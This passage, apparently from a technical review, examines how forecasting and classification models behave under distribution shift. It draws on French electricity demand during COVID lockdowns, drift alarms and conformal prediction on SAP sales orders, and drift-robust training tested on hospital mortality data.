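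The table does not show this drawback, because Obst and colleagues added the Saturday model only when the lockdown began. They added the fine-tuned models, the Italian adjustment and the Kalman filters with a break at the same time. The six new methods each started with a weight of one twelfth, so together they immediately took half the total weight. If the Saturday model had been in the combination all along, the algorithm would probably have reduced its weight to almost nothing by March.

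### What the researchers knew in advance

The results are somewhat better than a forecaster could have expected in March 2020, because Obst and colleagues used observed temperatures. A real day-ahead forecast has to use predicted temperatures, and errors in those would have added to errors in the demand forecast. Obst and colleagues chose observed temperatures so that others could reproduce the work with public data, and the choice is fair to every method in the comparison.

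They also set the date of the break by hand. They chose 16 March because behaviour had already changed by then, although the lockdown officially began at midday on the 17th. This was reasonable for a lockdown, since a forecaster following the news could have picked nearly the same date, but choosing a date would be harder for a change that nobody announces.

The Saturday model and the Italian adjustment involved more hindsight, because Obst and colleagues justified both with charts of demand during the lockdown. A forecaster might well have guessed on the first day that weekdays would look like Saturdays and that France would follow Italy, but could not have known how good either guess was. The forecaster might also have tried comparisons that worked less well, such as August or the Christmas holidays.

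### Updating without a known date

A model can also update after every observation, without anyone specifying a break in the data. Bayram, Aupke and colleagues (2023) call this passive adaptation in *DA-LSTM*; active adaptation starts only when a detector signals drift. Passive adaptation suits electricity forecasting because the labels, here the actual demand, arrive continuously.

In *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19*, Prabowo, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared fixed and continually updated models for 13 groups of buildings in Melbourne. They trained each model on three months of data, then adjusted the continually updated ones slightly after every new hourly reading.

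At one group of buildings, the average error of a fixed neural network rose from 18 kWh before the first lockdown to 180 kWh during it. Copying the reading from a week earlier gave an error of 57 kWh. The updated version of the same network remained usable, though its error rose from 11 to 21 kWh.

For ten of the 13 groups, the group's best method had a lower error in the first lockdown than before it. Prabowo and colleagues conclude that lockdowns were easier to forecast once models could adapt, because demand varied less. However, they measure error in kilowatt-hours, and many buildings also used less electricity, so an error can shrink in kilowatt-hours while staying the same as a share of demand.

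### The IEEE competition

The engineering association IEEE supported a competition to find forecasting methods for the period after the first lockdowns. The organisers supplied data from a city they did not name. Contestants had to forecast hourly demand 16 to 40 hours ahead, for 30 days in January and February 2021. They received the data one day at a time and had to use weather forecasts instead of the observed temperatures used in the French study. The rules also banned outside data.

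*Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022) reports that 37 teams started and 20 finished. Only nine clearly beat a simple benchmark, which copied demand from the latest complete day of the same type (weekday, Saturday or Sunday). On the leaderboard in Farrokhabadi's *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*, the benchmark's average error was 15.5 MW and the winner's was 10.8 MW. These errors were roughly 1.4% and 1.0% of average demand, which was about 1,100 MW.

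All the top teams retrained or updated their models with recent data, and three of the top four combined several models. But the competition began ten months after the first lockdown, so contestants already had plenty of pandemic data. It tested forecasting in an unsettled period, but could not show who would have forecast best when the first lockdown began. Farrokhabadi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the methods would withstand a similar event.

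### The winning method

*State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) describes how two of the French study's co-authors won the competition by extending their earlier approach. They first corrected the weather forecasts, reducing the average temperature error in 2020 from 3.0°C to 1.7°C. They then fitted several types of model to data from before 2020, adapted most of them with Kalman filters, corrected the results using the latest hourly errors, and combined the forecasts.

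For a neural network, the researchers froze every layer except the last, which the Kalman filter adjusted. This is the same idea as keeping an additive model's curves and changing their multipliers.

| Average error in the competition period | Linear regression | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| No Kalman filter | 22.8 MW | 22.7 MW |
| Q = 0 | 15.7 MW | 17.0 MW |
| Q = 0, with a break in March 2020 | 14.4 MW | 28.4 MW |
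| Q fitted to data before 2020 | 14.9 MW | 15.3 MW |
| Q fitted to data before 2020, with a break | 13.6 MW | 14.3 MW |
| Larger Q, chosen on 2020 data | 11.2 MW | 12.4 MW |
| Variances updated over time | 11.5 MW | 12.7 MW |

In France in spring 2020, the additive model with Q = 0 and a break had done nearly as well as the best Kalman filter. By early 2021, the competition's additive model did worse with this setting than with no filter. One likely reason is that with Q = 0 the filter gives equal weight to everything after the break, so it reacts slowly again after a few months. Demand had kept changing since March 2020, and filters with a larger Q could follow those changes.

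The last row uses VIKING, which estimates the variances along with the multipliers. It treats the logarithms of σ² and Q as changing a little at each step, and updates them from the forecast errors. The user doesn't have to enter the date of a break, but still has to choose how quickly the variances can change. VIKING did nearly as well as a large Q chosen using data from 2020, and better than the filters based on earlier data.

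During the competition, de Vilmarest and Goude kept changing their method. On one day they replaced their combination of models with the single model that had done best in the previous week. At other times they added a simple benchmark or a second way of combining forecasts, then removed it when results got worse. Their final error was 10.84 MW, but it would have been 10.51 MW if they had kept their first method throughout. They had judged their models on too few days, and they concluded that they should have trusted the combination.

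Ziel (2021), in *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*, describes the method that came third. Ziel did not choose a single training window but fitted each type of model to eight different ones, from 28 days to about three years. In one example, the best combination used five models, including two with about three years of data and one with less than three months. It had an error about 10% lower than the best single model. The weight of model k was proportional to

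η_k × exp(−η_k R_k)

where R_k falls when the model would have improved the combined forecast, and η_k controls how strongly its weight reacts. The weights can therefore shift between models with long and short histories as conditions change.

### The 2025 re-analysis and the energy crisis

Doumèche, Bach and colleagues later applied a new method to the competition data. It starts from an additive model with effects g_j and lets each one change smoothly over time:

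load = h₀(t) + Σ (1 + h_j(t)) × g_j(x_j)

A penalty keeps each h close to zero and smooth unless the data support a change. A computer can find the best curves exactly and quickly, so the researchers could try thousands of settings. Their average error was 9.9 MW, about 9% below the winner's. But they worked with the competition data years afterwards, while de Vilmarest and Goude had to submit a forecast every day. When Doumèche and colleagues used the winners' inputs and effects, the error was 10.5 MW, which is what the winners' error would have been without their daily changes.

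The same study includes a second real shock, in autumn 2022, when high energy prices and a government campaign led French consumers to save electricity. Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023), in *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, found that demand from 10 October 2022 to 1 March 2023 was 10.6% below the level expected from the temperature and the season. The starts of this period and of the first lockdown were the two largest breaks between 2018 and 2023. The energy crisis lasted longer than the first lockdown, and demand took about five weeks to move to its new level.

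Between September 2022 and February 2023, a fixed additive model had an average error of 3.5%. A Kalman filter with a fitted Q reduced it to 1.9%, VIKING to 1.8% and the new method to 1.5%. These results are encouraging because the models adapted to a different kind of shock, but a five-week transition gave them more time to adapt than the sudden lockdown had.

Doumèche, Bach and colleagues chose the new method's settings by testing them on data from April and May 2020. Developers usually use the months just before the test period, but those contained no comparable break. Data from the first lockdown helped the researchers choose how quickly the model should adapt, although they could not use it to predict how much electricity people would save in 2022. Before March 2020, nobody had such an example for France.

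Better inputs can also help. Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues used mobile-phone data to estimate how many people were at work. Demand rose with this number, and the relationship was the same during holidays as on ordinary days. A model with this input could therefore learn from past holidays how demand changes when fewer people go to work. Part of what looks like concept drift in a calendar-based model would then be covariate shift.

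In the energy crisis, adding the phone data reduced the error of the fixed additive model from 3.5% to 3.3%, and that of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, from 3.5% to 2.7%. The Kalman filter was more accurate than both even without phone data, with an error of 1.9%, and adding the data reduced this to 1.7%. The number of people at work explained some of the change in demand, but phone data do not record whether households and businesses also saved electricity by turning down the heating.

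## Supply-chain records: drift alarms that did not separate harmless change from failure

Unlike power companies, many companies learn late whether a model's predictions were right, so they often monitor its inputs instead, with an alarm that goes off when new inputs differ enough from the training data. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) tested such alarms on eight prediction tasks, using one company's sales orders from before and during the pandemic. The alarms went off for all eight tasks, although reliability, by Lee's measure, barely fell on one and nearly collapsed on three.

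### Comparing old and new inputs

Banks commonly use the population stability index to check whether current customers resemble those in a model's training data. The method sorts an input's values into groups and compares each group's share in the two periods. The formula, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) give it in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, is

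index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose 20% of an airline's customers book at most three days ahead, 30% book 4 to 20 days ahead and 50% book more than 20 days ahead. During a pandemic, the shares become 50%, 30% and 20%. The first and last groups each add 0.3 × ln 2.5, or about 0.27, to the index and the middle group adds nothing, so the total is about 0.55. By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and 0.25 or more means a substantial one. IATA's real booking figures for May 2019 and May 2020 give about 0.30. The index becomes infinite if a category, such as a new product code, appears in only one of the two periods.

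The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. In the booking example it is 30 percentage points, because the share of customers who book within three days rose from 20% to 50%. The statistic requires values with a natural order, which product codes do not have. In large samples, the accompanying test also flags trivial changes. If the share of men among a bank's customers moves from 50% to 50.5% in a sample of 100,000, du Pisanie and colleagues calculate a p-value of 0.15%, so the test flags a shift that hardly any bank would care about.

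Maximum mean discrepancy compares all inputs together. It uses a similarity function that is close to 1 for two records that are nearly alike and close to 0 for two that are very different:

MMD² = average similarity of two old records + average similarity of two new records − 2 × average similarity of an old and a new record

The result is about zero if the distributions match. To judge whether a larger value could be due to chance, the analyst shuffles the "old" and "new" tags many times and recalculates the result each time.

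An analyst can also train a classifier to tell old records from new ones and test it on records it has not seen. If it does no better than guessing, it has found no shift. But an input that rises with time, such as an order number, will let the classifier separate old from new in any year. All four methods examine only P(x), as does the subset scan in the airline study.

### One index, three outcomes

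An index of 0.55 does not show whether predictions got worse. Suppose the airline's model has different error rates for late, middle and early bookers, and these rates stay the same when the mix of customers changes.

| Error rate for late, middle and early bookers | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30%, 10%, 5% | 11.5% | 19% |
| 5%, 10%, 30% | 19% | 11.5% |

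The index is the same in every row, but the error can stay level, rise or fall. With concept drift, the error can also rise while the index stays at zero. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026), engineers still use such measures as a substitute for accuracy, although the measures correlate only weakly with actual losses.

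### Alarms when nothing has changed

In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with daily batches drawn at random from the reference data, so every alarm was false. With an alarm threshold of 0.2, the stability index raised an alarm on all 30 days when batches had 50 records, on about 12 days with 150 and on fewer than 2 with 200. Chance explains most of this, because with ten groups and a large reference dataset, the index averages about 9/m for a batch of m records even without drift, which is 0.18 for 50 records and 0.045 for 200.

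Maximum mean discrepancy rarely gave a false alarm, but with default settings it also missed nearly every shift that Singh introduced. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test seemed to do best. It detected the largest shift, which changed people's ages by 20 years, on up to 90% of days, with less than one false alarm in 30 days. That false-alarm rate is suspiciously low, since a test at the 5% level should average 1.5 false alarms in 30 days on a single input, and the dataset has 14 inputs. For batches of up to 200 records, the detailed results are also identical with and without a correction for testing many inputs, although the correction should make alarms rarer.

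Monitoring a model's errors does not fully solve the problem either. *What Changed?* (2026) reports tests of error-based detectors on artificial data streams. Even with settings that produced no false alarms on stable data, the detectors raised alarms when only the inputs had changed, which would have prompted needless retraining. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a monitor for a model's probabilities that limits false alarms but can also go off when the probabilities become more accurate.

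### Conformal prediction and coverage

Lee measured failure with conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Fit the model to one part of the records and keep another part for calibration.
2. For each calibration record, calculate a score for how poorly the true answer fits the model's prediction.
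3. Find the threshold that 90% of these scores do not exceed.
4. For a new case, include every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage of about 90% if the calibration records and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which will produce larger sets. It no longer holds when the distribution changes.

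In Lee's version, called adaptive prediction sets, an answer's score is its own probability plus the probabilities of all more likely answers. Suppose a model gives four shipping conditions probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Their scores are 0.60, 0.85, 0.95 and 1.00, so with a threshold of 0.90 the set contains the first two.

### Eight tasks on the same records

The records come from the software company SAP. Klein, Biehl and colleagues published 500,908 sales orders in *SALT* (2025), which one anonymous company had entered between 2018 and 2020. The models predict fields that an employee would otherwise fill in, such as the payment terms, the shipping point or the plant that supplies the goods. *RelBench v2* (2026), a benchmark collection that includes the records, describes them as supply-chain and order-fulfilment data.

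For each task, Lee trained 50 LightGBM models on orders from before February 2020. LightGBM is a type of gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The 50 models differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Lee used half of the orders from February to June 2020 for calibration and the other half for a first check of coverage. The final test used orders from July 2020 onwards.

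| Field to predict | Possible answers | Coverage, February–June | Coverage from July | Drop in points | Top input's share of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 | 54.2% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 | 50.7% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 | 47.3% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 | 48.8% |
| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 | 28.9% |
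| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 | 23.9% |
| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 | 23.7% |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 42.6% |

Maximum mean discrepancy, the old-versus-new classifier and the stability index all flagged drift in every task. Lee set the threshold for the index at 0.002, one fiftieth of the usual 0.1, so it is not surprising that the index flagged them all. None of the three measures had a correlation above 0.19 with the loss of coverage.

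A higher threshold would not have helped much, because five of the tasks use the same order-level inputs, and a detector that examines only inputs must give the same output for all five. Those tasks include both the worst result, for payment terms, and the best, for the sales office. In Lee's data, the average Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is 0.50 for each of the five order-level tasks and 0.86 for each of the three item-level tasks, although all three collapses were in order-level tasks.

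### A warning sign inside the model

Lee proposes a warning sign that is available before deployment. Shapley values divide each prediction among the inputs according to how much each input contributed to it. Averaging their absolute size over many orders gives each input's importance, and Lee's measure is the top input's share of the total:

C = importance of the top input / total importance of all inputs

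A model with a high C should do worse when its top input stops being informative, because its other inputs carry little weight. In an idealised form, the model's probability for an answer is C × g + (1 − C) × h, where g is the probability based on the top input and h is the probability based on all the others. Suppose that after a shift, the top input gives the true answer a probability of 0%, while the others give it 80%. The model then gives the true answer 61% if C is 0.24, but only 37% if C is 0.54.

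The rank correlation between C and the loss of coverage was 0.83 on the eight tasks, and 0.85 on 16 tasks after Lee added eight datasets from other fields. Lee suggests treating a model as vulnerable if C is above 40%.

The sales office is a false positive, because its C of 42.6% was above the limit but it lost almost no coverage. Lee attributes this to another input whose values stayed familiar. A simpler explanation is that two offices account for 99% of the data, as Klein and colleagues report, so a prediction set containing both would nearly always be right. The shipping point was also above the limit, but its coverage barely fell in most runs.

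The eight additional datasets provide less support than one would expect from that many. Four had no real shift, so their coverage could hardly have fallen. Of the other four, a dataset on forest types had a C of 49.8% and lost 82 points of coverage, as predicted. But one on network attacks lost 16 points on average with a C of only 21%. Lee left out a ninth dataset because it has only three possible answers. It had a C of 48.9% and lost no coverage, and including it lowers the correlation to 0.65.

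The warning sign also works poorly for other kinds of model. The correlation on the eight tasks was 0.30 for random forests and 0.43 for a neural network, neither statistically significant. The neural network lost 78 points on the sales group and 61 on payment terms, with a C of about 28% on each. Results varied even among gradient-boosted trees. CatBoost's C for the shipping condition was 53.7%, slightly higher than LightGBM's, but CatBoost lost only 1.1 points while LightGBM lost 71.6.

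LightGBM may have been a poor choice for these records. In Klein and colleagues' tests without tuning, it did worse than always ranking the most common answer first on three of the four tasks with the largest losses in Lee's study: payment terms, sales group and shipping point. Chance in training also affected the results. For the sales group, average coverage after July was 12.4% but the median was 0.5%, so a few successful runs raised the average.

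### Turnover, the pandemic or something else

The order's document number was the most important input for predicting the shipping condition and the sales group. Only about 2% of these numbers appear in both the training and the test data, since each new order gets a new number. A model that relies on them would probably fail in any year, so these failures were probably caused by the routine change in order numbers rather than by the pandemic.

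Lee's placebo test counts against this explanation, because new numbers alone did not cause a collapse there. Models trained on 2018 data, calibrated on the first half of 2019 and tested on the second half lost at most 2.0 points of coverage, even though the test orders also had new numbers.

But this does not show that the pandemic caused the drop in coverage. Coverage was still close to normal between February and June 2020, when the first lockdowns began, and collapsed only in the data from July onwards. All the orders come from one company, so a reorganisation or a new numbering system that summer could have had the same effect. Klein and colleagues warn that some categories in the company's system change over time, though they say this does not affect the fields to be predicted.

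It is also unclear how far the models themselves failed. According to Lee, accuracy rose in six of the eight tasks, including all three in which coverage collapsed. It rose by 11.9 points for the shipping condition. Coverage may have collapsed partly because of how the sets are built. If a model gives its first choice a probability of 98% and the threshold is 0.90, the first choice's score exceeds the threshold and the set is empty. An empty set counts as a miss even when the first choice is right. Implementations can avoid this by always keeping the likeliest answer, but Lee does not mention doing so. The models for the three collapsed tasks did become more confident, and their sets shrank. Lee interprets this as confident error, which is possible, but we would need the share of empty sets to tell the two explanations apart.

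### Retraining and adaptive sets

Retraining every quarter raised coverage for the shipping condition by 18.9 percentage points. This gain is uncertain because it comes from a single random seed, and its p-value rises from 0.036 to 0.11 after correction for testing three tasks. For the sales group, retraining raised coverage only from 0.0% to 2.2%.

Adaptive conformal inference, Gibbs and Candès' method, leaves the model as it is and changes the size of the sets. After each case it updates the target error rate α_t:

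α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − err_t)

Here α is the desired error rate, γ is the step size, and err_t is 1 if the last set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005. After about 23 misses in a row, α_t falls below zero and the set includes every possible answer.

This is why the method can promise the right coverage in the long run for any sequence of data. After T cases, the average error rate differs from α by at most

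(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

where α₁ is the starting value. With the numbers above, this is 18 points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 points after 10,000. A larger γ speeds up the adjustment but makes the size of the sets less stable. Gibbs and Candès' later paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives a version that adapts without knowing the size of the shift in advance.

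On the three collapsed tasks, the adaptive method restored 48 to 72 points of coverage. But for the sales group, the sets grew to 74% to 89% of the 459 possible answers, so an employee would have had to choose from at least 340 groups. For the shipping condition, the sets held about 30% of the 45 options, and Lee considers only this task still usable. The method also needs the true answer after every prediction, which a lender doesn't have but a sales department does once an employee completes the order.

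### Estimating accuracy without labels

If labels arrive late, a company can try to estimate the model's current error from old labelled records. Importance weighting gives each old record the weight P_new(x)/P_old(x), so that the old records match the new mix of inputs. In the booking example, the weights are 2.5 for late bookers, 1 for the middle group and 0.4 for early bookers. With old error rates of 30%, 10% and 5%, the weighted average is 19%, which matches the new error in the table. The estimate is right only if P(y|x) has not changed.

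Leest and colleagues tested importance weighting on a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. They measured the model's performance by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted departures that were correct with the share of actual departures the model found. When customers became less active, importance weighting estimated the score to within 0.01, while assuming no change gave an error of 0.12. In another test, a fault in joining data tables recorded half the customers as inactive. The importance-weighting estimate was then off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 from assuming no change, because many customers with zero recorded activity were still using the service.

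A method based on optimal transport, which assumes that the recorded inputs have changed but the outcomes have not, had the opposite problem, with an error of 0.05 for the data fault and 0.41 for the change in behaviour. Leest and colleagues therefore propose tracking faults in the data pipeline separately and reproducing both kinds of change on old labelled records. This generally improved the estimates in their experiments with simulated faults, but it requires a company to know which part of its pipeline has failed.

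Another approach is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) use this approach to raise an alarm only when the share of cases with a high predicted error grows beyond a set tolerance. The second model only has to roughly separate large errors from small ones. In their tests, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors but identified 40% to 90% of the high-error cases. The method's false-alarm guarantee assumes that cases with a high predicted but low actual error do not become more common. Because the second model sees only the inputs, it can also miss concept drift entirely.

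More recent work tries to make these estimates less dependent on the original model. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds the predictions of a separate, broadly trained model, because the original model's outputs become misleading under shift. It combines the two models' predictions into substitute labels and measures how often the original model's predictions match them. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains an evaluator on many past cases, each pairing a measured shift with the resulting accuracy, then adapts it to a new model with a few labelled examples. Neither approach can confirm its estimate without new labels, and an evaluator trained on past shifts may be wrong about an unfamiliar one.

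### Drift measures as an early indicator in hospitals

*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) found a closer link between drift and performance in intensive-care data. The study used 239,246 admissions to a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019 and trained models on each year's data to predict deaths in hospital. One analysis grouped the years by how similar their data were, and another by how well models from one year worked in the others. Both split the period into an earlier and a later part, and the two dividing points were about a year apart. Nearly all the tests of association between the two groupings gave p-values of 0.02 or 0.03.

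The evidence is weaker than it appears from these p-values, because the tests treat the 12 years as independent observations. If each analysis had cut the period at a random point, the two breaks would have been at most a year apart about a quarter of the time. Also, the main shift was the planned switch to new diagnosis codes. Anonymisation makes the dates uncertain by up to a year, and the researchers analysed the whole period afterwards, so they did not show that an alarm would have come early.

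In a Canadian study, *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) found the opposite pattern in 239,235 chest X-rays from before and after the arrival of COVID-19. Their detector flagged the first wave, but the model's average AUC across 14 conditions hardly changed. When they shifted the data artificially, scores for individual conditions changed more than the averages, so the stable average does not rule out a decline for one condition. The detector also needed a lot of data. When the researchers raised the share of male patients, it detected a 40% increase with 4,000 images, but with 500 it missed every increase they tried.

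Kore and colleagues suggest collecting labels and retesting the model when a drift alarm goes off, much as nurses' complaints led Michigan's hospital to review its sepsis alerts. A small test can reveal a large drop in performance. In Lee's data, for example, the prediction sets for payment terms would have missed the true answer in about 2 of 20 orders before July 2020 and about 17 of 20 afterwards.

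## Surgery and intensive care: tests of training methods meant to withstand drift

Monitoring detects drift only after it has begun, so researchers have also tried to train models that withstand it. A group in Munich and Ulm tested simple precautions on the records of surgical patients, and a group in Toronto and Stanford tested more elaborate methods on intensive-care records. Neither group found a method that clearly outperformed ordinary training. A few newer methods have outperformed it, mostly where the drift continued a trend already visible in the training data.

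### The methods and their assumptions

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, looks for the model f with the lowest average error on the training records:

minimise (1/n) Σ ℓ(y_i, f(x_i))

Here n is the number of records and ℓ is the loss, which measures how far a prediction is from the label. Every record counts equally, whatever its date.

Importance weighting multiplies each record's loss by a weight:

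minimise (1/n) Σ w_i × ℓ(y_i, f(x_i)), with w_i = P_new(x_i) / P_old(x_i)

Leest and colleagues used the same weights to estimate a model's error. When used in training, the weights make the model concentrate on kinds of case that have become more common. The method assumes that P(y|x) has stayed the same and that every kind of new case also occurs in the old records. Weighting therefore cannot help with a disease that did not exist when the hospital collected its data. It also makes the estimates noisier. With the weights from the booking example, 1,000 old bookings carry about as much information as 613 equally weighted ones. Such schemes also need data from the target period during training, as Cai and Ye (2025) point out in *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data*, so nobody in 2019 could have calculated the weights for April 2020.

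Distributionally robust optimisation replaces the average error with a worst case:

minimise over f: the maximum, over all Q in U, of E_Q[ℓ(y, f(x))]

U is the set of distributions the developer wants to guard against, and E_Q is the average under distribution Q. U often contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the training distribution. A small distance gives little protection, but a large one makes the model less accurate on ordinary cases because it is also trained for unlikely ones.

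In a common version, GroupDRO, U contains every possible mixture of the groups in the training data. Suppose model A is wrong on 8%, 10% and 18% of cases in three equally large groups, and model B on 12%, 13% and 13%. Ordinary training favors A because its average error is lower (12.0% versus 12.7%). GroupDRO favors B because its error cannot exceed 13%, whatever the mix of the three groups. B's error could still exceed 13% on a fourth group, or if the relation between inputs and outcome changed within a group. GroupDRO has worked well on the problem it was designed for. *Semantic-Aware Co-Parallel Network for Cross-Scene Hyperspectral Image Classification* credits it with a significant rise in accuracy for the worst-performing group.

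Domain generalisation treats past periods or places as separate "domains" and tries to learn patterns that hold in all of them. Invariant risk minimisation looks for an internal representation of the inputs for which the same final classifier is best in every domain. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of the model's internal representation. Domain adversarial learning trains a second network to predict which domain a record came from, and the main network to prevent it from doing so. According to *Out of distribution learning in bioinformatics*, domain generalisation assumes that P(y|x) stays stable, or changes smoothly, while the inputs change. It needs no data from the future, but the past domains have to differ from each other in roughly the way the future will differ from them.

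Unsupervised domain adaptation also uses inputs from the new period, without their labels. It often applies the same penalties to make the model's internal representations of old and new records similar. This can make predictions worse under label shift. Suppose the representations separate patients who die from those who survive, and the death rate rises from 1% in the old period to 2% in the new one. To make the two periods match, the network has to place half of the new period's deaths among the survivors.

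Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training records and keeps their labels. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) added copies of hospital records with some information missing, because a patient's record is incomplete early in a stay. In their earlier work, this had raised the AUC one day after admission by around 4%. Augmentation helps if the developer correctly guesses how the inputs will change and the change does not affect the outcome. Adversarial training is a form of augmentation that uses inputs altered to cause wrong predictions.

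Regularisation penalises complicated models, for example those with large coefficients, and an ensemble combines the predictions of several models. Both reduce errors that come from chance patterns in the training data, but they do little if all the models have learned a relation that no longer holds.

| Method | Main assumption | Data needed from the new period |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | P(y\|x) is unchanged and the old records include every kind of new case | Inputs |
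| Distributionally robust optimisation | The new distribution belongs to the chosen set | None |
| Domain generalisation | What held across past domains will hold in the next | None |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Records that look alike to the model have similar outcomes | Inputs |
| Data augmentation | The developer has anticipated the change | None |
| Regularisation and ensembles | Chance patterns cause a large part of the error | None |

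### Deaths after surgery in Munich

Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, asked whether simple steps during training could have protected a model from the first wave of COVID-19. They used automated software to fit 649 models of six types that predicted death in hospital after an operation. The data came from 102,666 surgical cases at a German university hospital between June 2014 and December 2019. The inputs, all known before the operation, included age, medication, laboratory values and the type of operation. They tested the models on 4,802 patients from January to March 2020, of whom 49 died, and on 2,251 from April and May, of whom 22 died.

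For 269 of the models, they took no precautions. For the rest, they tried one of three:

- "Weight" multiplied each patient's input values by a factor that rose from 1/2040 on the first day of the data to 1 on the last.
- "6 months" used only the 11,161 cases from June to December 2019.
- "Scaled" subtracted the mean from each numerical input and divided by the standard deviation.

None of the three methods prevented the decline. The table shows the average scores of the models trained without them. The AUPR, or area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. Guessing would score about 0.01, because about 1% of patients died.

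| Model type | AUC, held-out cases 2014–2019 | AUC, January–March 2020 | AUC, April–May 2020 | AUPR, held-out cases 2014–2019 | AUPR, January–March 2020 | AUPR, April–May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised regression | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| XGBoost | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
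| Neural network | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Ensemble of several types | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| All 269 models | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The ensembles had the highest scores in the pandemic, but they lost about as much as the other types.

The fall in average AUPR from 0.22 to 0.07 probably overstates the damage. On held-out cases from 2014 to 2019 the average was only 0.12, so the models had done unusually well in early 2020. The pandemic figure also depends on only 22 deaths. If three of those patients had received the three highest scores, they alone would have added 3/22, or 0.14, to the AUPR. Kagerbauer and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for most model types, but these come from comparing many models on the same patients. They show that nearly all the models did worse on these 22 deaths, but are much weaker evidence of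 how the models would have done on other patients in the pandemic.

Two of the three precautions were also weak tests of the ideas behind them. "Weight" changed the patients' data instead of their influence on the model, so a 60-year-old who had surgery halfway through the period entered the training data as a 30-year-old. Multiplying each patient's loss by the factor would have made old cases count for less. Scaling could hardly affect the tree-based models, since a tree splits patients by whether a value is above or below a cut-off, and scaling does not change the order of the values. "6 months" was a fairer test, but it removed 89% of the cases and would have left only about 90 deaths to learn from. Even the most recent of the remaining cases came from before the pandemic.

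### Recovery without retraining

In an earlier study with a longer follow-up, *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (Andonov, Ulm and colleagues, 2023), the same group trained XGBoost and a neural network on cases up to March 2020 and tested them until October 2021. The first-wave figures appear to come from the same 2,251 patients and 22 deaths, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

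| AUC | Before the pandemic | April–May 2020 | June–September 2020 | October 2020–May 2021 | June–October 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.951 | 0.914 | 0.931 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| Neural network | 0.942 | 0.914 | 0.907 | 0.958 | 0.899 |

XGBoost recovered almost completely without retraining. The hospital postponed planned operations during the first wave, and emergencies rose from 18.0% to 22.8% of cases before falling to 18.3% by June. At a fixed threshold, the model flagged 77% of the patients who died in the first wave, up from 72% before it, but false alarms rose from 73 to 106 per 1,000 survivors. Staff would have noticed more alarms rather than more missed cases, as with the sepsis alerts in Michigan.

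Andonov and colleagues also retrained both models with the first-wave cases included. On data from June to September 2020, retraining lowered XGBoost's AUC from 0.931 to 0.907 and the neural network's from 0.907 to 0.747. They conclude that hospitals should not retrain too early, because the change may be temporary.

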